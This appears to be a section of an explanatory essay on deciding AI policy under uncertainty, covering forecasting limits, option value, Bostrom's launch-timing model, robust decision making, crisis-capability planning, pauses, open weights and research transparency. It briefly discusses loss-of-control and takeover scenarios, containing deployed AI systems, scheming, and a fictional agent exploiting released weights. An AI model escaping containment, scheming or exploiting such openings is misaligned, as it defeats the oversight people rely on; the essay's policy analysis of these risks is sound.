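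Even after a real vote, people would see only one of the two outcomes. If a company slowed down and nothing terrible happened, supporters of the decision would say it had saved everyone, while sceptics would say there had never been any danger. Smaller decisions can provide some evidence. For example, Anthropic's pause of some of its riskier training in 2026 shows that a company in a race will sometimes slow down after a warning, though it doesn't show what would have happened without the pause.

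### Planning without a reliable date

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, is also cautious about what a forecaster's record can prove. Three AI models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can check this for AGI, which can arrive only once and hasn't yet. People who are well calibrated on precise questions about the next year may not be on vague questions about the next twenty years. The review cites an earlier study of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. The review also rates trends in computing power and investment as fairly reliable signals, and predictions of a particular year as unreliable.

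Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving, but chipmakers came to treat it as a schedule, because any company that fell behind it would lose to its rivals. A forecast that AGI is near could similarly attract money and speed up the race to build it, or it could frighten governments into slowing that race. A scenario that helped prevent a disaster by prompting governments to act would look like a failed prediction.

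The AI Futures Project now avoids this problem by forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. That makes its forecasts clearer, but if governments intervene, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasts were right.

RAND's researchers advise planners to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and not to build a plan around one date. Defence officials plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible, would matter enormously and would be hard to handle without preparation. A forecast alone helps them much less, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any particular action would make it 10% or 30%.

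This is good advice for choosing what to study, but it isn't enough to decide how much to spend. Many scenarios are plausible, important and demanding, and a government can't prepare fully for all of them, so it needs at least a rough sense of how likely each one is. The review concedes that people could use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

### Whether catastrophe stories distract from present harms

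Many critics of AI catastrophe scenarios worry instead that the stories draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* (2026), from the Catalan newspaper Ara, says that while some people debate how to avoid the apocalypse, a low-intensity "extinction" has already begun. RAND's review says that money and staff devoted to speculative scenarios are unavailable for present problems, and that badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors.

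Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) provide some direct evidence about the effect on public opinion. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

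That is a good answer to the claim that people can worry about only one thing at a time, but a weaker one to the claim about resources, because legislatures have limited days and regulators have limited staff. Reading a headline is also very different from spending years on a policy.

Some work helps with both kinds of harm. An agency that can test AI systems independently could look for discrimination in hiring software as well as for signs of scheming, and Kasirzadeh's argument implies that reducing present harms could also lower the risk of a later collapse. Other measures compete for the same staff and funding. An engineer who spends a year on ways to verify a pause in AI training can't spend that year helping a hospital find out why its software misdiagnoses some patients, and a government that funds the verification work will have to defend that choice to those patients.

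## Which decisions lower the risk across scenarios, and which trade one danger for another

When the future is uncertain, people have good reason to be slower to take steps they can't undo. In 1974, economists studying whether to build on wild land showed that the chance to learn more is itself a reason to put off an irreversible decision (Arrow and Fisher, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*; Claude Henry, in a separate paper).

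Option value is the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest. An owner who keeps the forest this year can still clear it for farming next year, but an owner who clears it now can't bring it back next year, even if it turns out to have held valuable genetic material.

### A worked example of option value

Suppose a company could release a powerful AI system now. There is a 0.9 chance that the release goes well, which has a value of 10, and a 0.1 chance of a permanent failure, which has a value of −50. The company could instead wait for a perfect test, which lowers the value of every outcome by 1, and cancel the release if the system fails.

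| Choice | The failure is permanent and costs 50 | People can repair the failure for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 |
| Wait for the test | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |

If the loss is permanent, waiting is twice as good as releasing now, and it remains worthwhile unless the delay reduces the benefit by more than 5. If the loss is repairable, releasing now is slightly better, and waiting would be worthwhile only if the delay reduced the benefit by less than 0.5.

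Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula. Option value is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the best average result of choosing before:

option value = E[max(release, cancel)] − max(E[release], E[cancel]) = 9 − 4 = 5

This can never be negative, since people can always ignore what they learn. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk, so a company that cared only about its average result should still pay up to 5 to wait.

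Waiting helps only if people learn from it. If the company learned nothing from the test in the example, waiting would give 4 − 1 = 3, which is worse than releasing now. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust tests on weaker AI systems and would consider a few more months of testing nearly useless, so they want a much longer halt.

Even when the loss would be permanent, whether to wait depends on how likely it is. If the chance of failure were 0.01 instead of 0.1, releasing now would give 9.4 and waiting 8.9. The OECD chapter cites a similar finding about forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

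The original proof also covered all-or-nothing choices, but many decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how widely to release a model. Several economists later argued that the result often fails for decisions of degree. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) replied that it holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

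### What delay costs

Waiting can do permanent harm too. A government that puts off spending on climate change until the science is clearer avoids wasting money it can't recover, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime.

About 170,000 people die every day, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that a well-aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because it assumes that people are safe if they don't play.

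His simplest calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would fall to 33%.

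Few people would accept everything this calculation implies. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of humanity that dies, so the same calculation would justify killing 96% of people for certain to give the rest 1,400 years each. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that life-years don't measure everything people want, such as for the world not to end.

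In Bostrom's more realistic models, people can wait while AI becomes safer. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance that a person dies that year and misses a launch that would have gone well. The table applies the simplest of these models to a starting risk of 50%.

| How much safety work cuts the risk each year | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
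|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its current level | None | 50% |
| By 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| By 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Waiting is pointless if safety work progresses very slowly, and soon becomes unnecessary if it progresses very fast. Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He also finds that people do better if they decide when to launch as test results come in, another example of option value. But this helps only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a test fails.

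All these results count only the interests of people alive today. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that he had set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk, which could have a completely different answer. About 62 million people die each year at the present rate. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, as Bostrom earlier estimated, and all count equally, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one part in 160 million. In the first year of the table's model, which counts only people alive today, the delay has to lower the risk by about 1.2 percentage points. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about a pause if only one of them counts future generations.

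### Robust decision making

These calculations need a probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Robust decision making lets people compare plans without first agreeing on that probability. RAND researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the method for long-term policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). A robust decision gives acceptable results in many scenarios, including ones that people think unlikely.

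Analysts run a computer model of a plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions. They look for the combinations that make the plan fail, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California did this with its 25-year plan. The plan cost far more than expected in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. The main cause was a combination of less rain, less of that rain reaching the groundwater, and a bigger effect of climate change on imported water. Any one or two of these alone did little harm.

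The agency could cut the number of bad futures to about 30 just by checking every five years whether supply was keeping up with demand and acting if it wasn't. It chose a version that also recycled more water and stored more in wet years, and that version failed in 25 futures. Much of the improvement came from being able to change course, so the agency didn't have to pay for every precaution at the start.

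The agency had a working model of its water supply, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI might escape human control. The count of failures depends on which futures the analysts chose to simulate, so it isn't a probability.

Choosing the more robust safety measure can mean a smaller expected reduction in risk. Suppose one measure lowers the risk by 5 percentage points in every scenario, while another lowers it by 9 points if AI progress is fast and does nothing otherwise. The first is more robust, but someone who is 70% sure that progress will be fast should expect the second to lower the risk by 6.3 points. Ord makes a related criticism in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, which lists choosing a plan that minimises regret, rather than one that maximises impact, as a mistake.

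### A trial run for AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tried a robust approach to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, using people's judgement instead of a computer model. They asked which abilities a government would need whatever kind of crisis it faced.

The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. A full set would have 32 scenarios, but the paper gives both 28 and 29 as the size of the finished set. If several scenarios fitted a combination, the team used the most severe one.

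The team then listed 65 government capabilities, each a type of action applied to a target. One is the ability to contain an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, the raters judged whether a capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored how much it would help and how much harm using it would do. Different governments could then apply different rules to the same ratings:

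| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | Helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | Helps at least partly, and the response fails without it |
| Worst case | Meets the "no substitute" test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

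Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system in use counted in 32%, the highest figure for any capability. Coordination seems to help a little in most crises, whereas containment matters in fewer but can stop the crisis.

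The other four rules all allow a capability that helps only partly, so they were likely to favour similar capabilities, which makes the agreement between the rules less surprising.

Mengesha and colleagues also warn against relying on the ranking. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They also gave every scenario equal weight, so the choice of scenarios affects the result. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards it. Most of the new scenarios fit GO-Science's "Take-Off" future better than "Slow Burn", so the results may be of little use if AI progress is slow.

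The ratings also suggest that partial preparation may achieve very little. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were each necessary for the response to succeed. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, they would all work only 28% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments start with two steps that take few resources, deciding now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis and checking that they have working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators.

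### Control and distribution

The power to contain AI systems is also dangerous in the wrong hands. Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes a conflict between policies of control and distribution. Control means limiting who can use the best models, study how they work or download them, and it makes most sense to people who fear misuse. Distribution means spreading AI widely and making governments and companies disclose how they use it, which appeals more to people who fear that a small group will seize power.

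A policy can lower the total risk of catastrophe and still raise the risk of an unrecoverable one. As an invented example, suppose that restricting the best models to governments and a few trusted companies halves the chance of catastrophic misuse, from 4% to 2%, but doubles the chance that someone uses AI to seize power, from 1% to 2%. Suppose also that people would not recover from one in ten of the misuse catastrophes and half of the seizures of power.

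| | Misuse | Seizure of power | Either catastrophe | Unrecoverable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 4% | 1% | 5% | 0.1 × 4% + 0.5 × 1% = 0.9% |
| Restricted access | 2% | 2% | 4% | 0.1 × 2% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.2% |

With different numbers, restriction could be better on both counts. Someone who expects AI-designed pathogens to threaten human survival would put the share of unrecoverable misuse much higher than one in ten.

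Barak thinks neither extreme would work and wants restrictions to be narrow and aimed at specific, measurable dangers. He also names measures that would help in most of his scenarios, including better alignment, stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, laws that stop governments from using AI to surveil people or grab power, and wide sharing of the economic gains.

Even improving alignment trades one danger for another, because AI systems that reliably follow orders will follow bad ones too. Barak points out that AI agents would not leak, resign or blow the whistle if a government told them to pursue its opponents. But he doesn't want companies to build AI systems that decide for themselves when to disobey, since such systems would often lack the context to judge and nobody elected them. He would rather give legislatures, courts, journalists and the public strong AI of their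 own. An AI monitor could read classified files that outsiders aren't allowed to see, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards.

The conflict is clearest in three decisions that governments and companies already face.

| Decision | Makes less likely | Makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Pause AI development | Someone deploys a misaligned system before researchers understand it | Secret projects, abuse of the power to enforce the pause, and a sudden leap when it ends |
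| Release model weights openly | A few companies or governments monopolise AI | Misuse, and the spread of a dangerous model that nobody can recall |
| Publish AI research | Hidden dangers, and models secretly loyal to one person | Rivals and criminals copy powerful methods |

### A pause

People who argue about a pause often mean different things by it. Barak lists six activities it could stop: training bigger models, improving existing ones, all AI research, only research that makes models more capable, wider use of AI, and running models already in service. If companies had to stop training but could keep selling, they might compete even harder for customers before training restarted. If governments banned only capability research, inspectors would have to tell it apart from safety research, which is often difficult. A developer might also disguise training as ordinary use of a model.

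Barak thinks the best reason to pause is to let alignment research catch up. He is less confident that governments would use the time well. They reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and AI may look more like climate change until a late stage. A pause could also protect the leading companies from competition, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the countries that already had the bomb. He still wants more research on verification and thinks a verified pause should be an option.

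Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. The leading developer could use up its own lead on safety work, which needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He prefers this option, but leads are now a few months at most. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might exempt the military and so push AI towards secrecy and weapons. An international ban strict enough to work might never end, and enforcing it might require something close to a global police state. A looser ban would leave AI development to the countries least willing to cooperate. Bostrom also warns that pausing too early could look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later pause.

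MIRI's researchers want governments to build the means for a halt, and their sharpest disagreement with others is about timing. Bostrom would pause once AGI exists, because researchers could then learn the most. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the first system able to take over, nobody could safely study it, and Bostrom's pause might begin too late. An earlier pause avoids that danger, but researchers would learn less because they would have only weaker systems to study. The AI Futures Project's Plan A puts its long pause between these two points. Ord thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the US and China are both possible.

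### Open weights

Releasing a model's weights lets anyone run the model and change it. Of the three decisions, this one fits the option-value example best, because a company that keeps the weights private can still publish them later but can't take them back once they're published. Agent-4 exploits this in the AI Futures Project's follow-up story.

The option to release later is worth less if someone else is about to release a similar model, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Barak agrees that open models will eventually make it impossible to keep the relevant knowledge from attackers, and treats restrictions as a way to gain time to build defences. The delay achieves very little if nobody builds them.

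The value of a delay also depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, where Barak expects defenders to gain most, he considers getting AI to them at least as important as keeping it from attackers. Attackers seeking biological weapons may be able to get the materials and equipment and lack only the knowledge. A company could therefore test a model for biological dangers before releasing its weights, and worry less about its ability to find software flaws.

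MIRI's researchers have a stronger reason to oppose open weights for very capable models, because a halt can't be enforced on copies that people have already downloaded. People who fear a monopoly could reply that the halt would give its enforcers too much power. Offering a model widely through the developer's own servers is a partial compromise, but the developer still decides who may use it.

### Research transparency

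Barak was pleasantly surprised that Plan A includes total research transparency, since people often expect a plan for slowing AI to rely on control. He notes that fear of misuse leads other people to favor restricting information about AI research.

Whether publishing helps depends on what else governments have agreed. Under Plan A's limits and inspections, a rival that learns a better method can't use it freely. In an unrestricted race, the same publication could help a careless developer catch up within weeks. It would also shorten any lead that a responsible company had hoped to use for safety work. People who think safety depends on one country or company staying ahead will therefore oppose publishing. Barak also wants the US and its allies to stay ahead, but thinks they should do so mainly by building more computing and energy capacity, which doesn't require keeping research secret.

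Publishing a warning about an incident is much less risky than publishing training methods. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to find incidents of its own. Its warning was useful but gave nobody a better way to train a model. Auditors can also inspect training methods privately, as METR's researchers now can at Anthropic, although the public then has to trust the auditors. Publishing the methods is harder to justify before rivals have accepted limits, because nobody can make the methods secret again.
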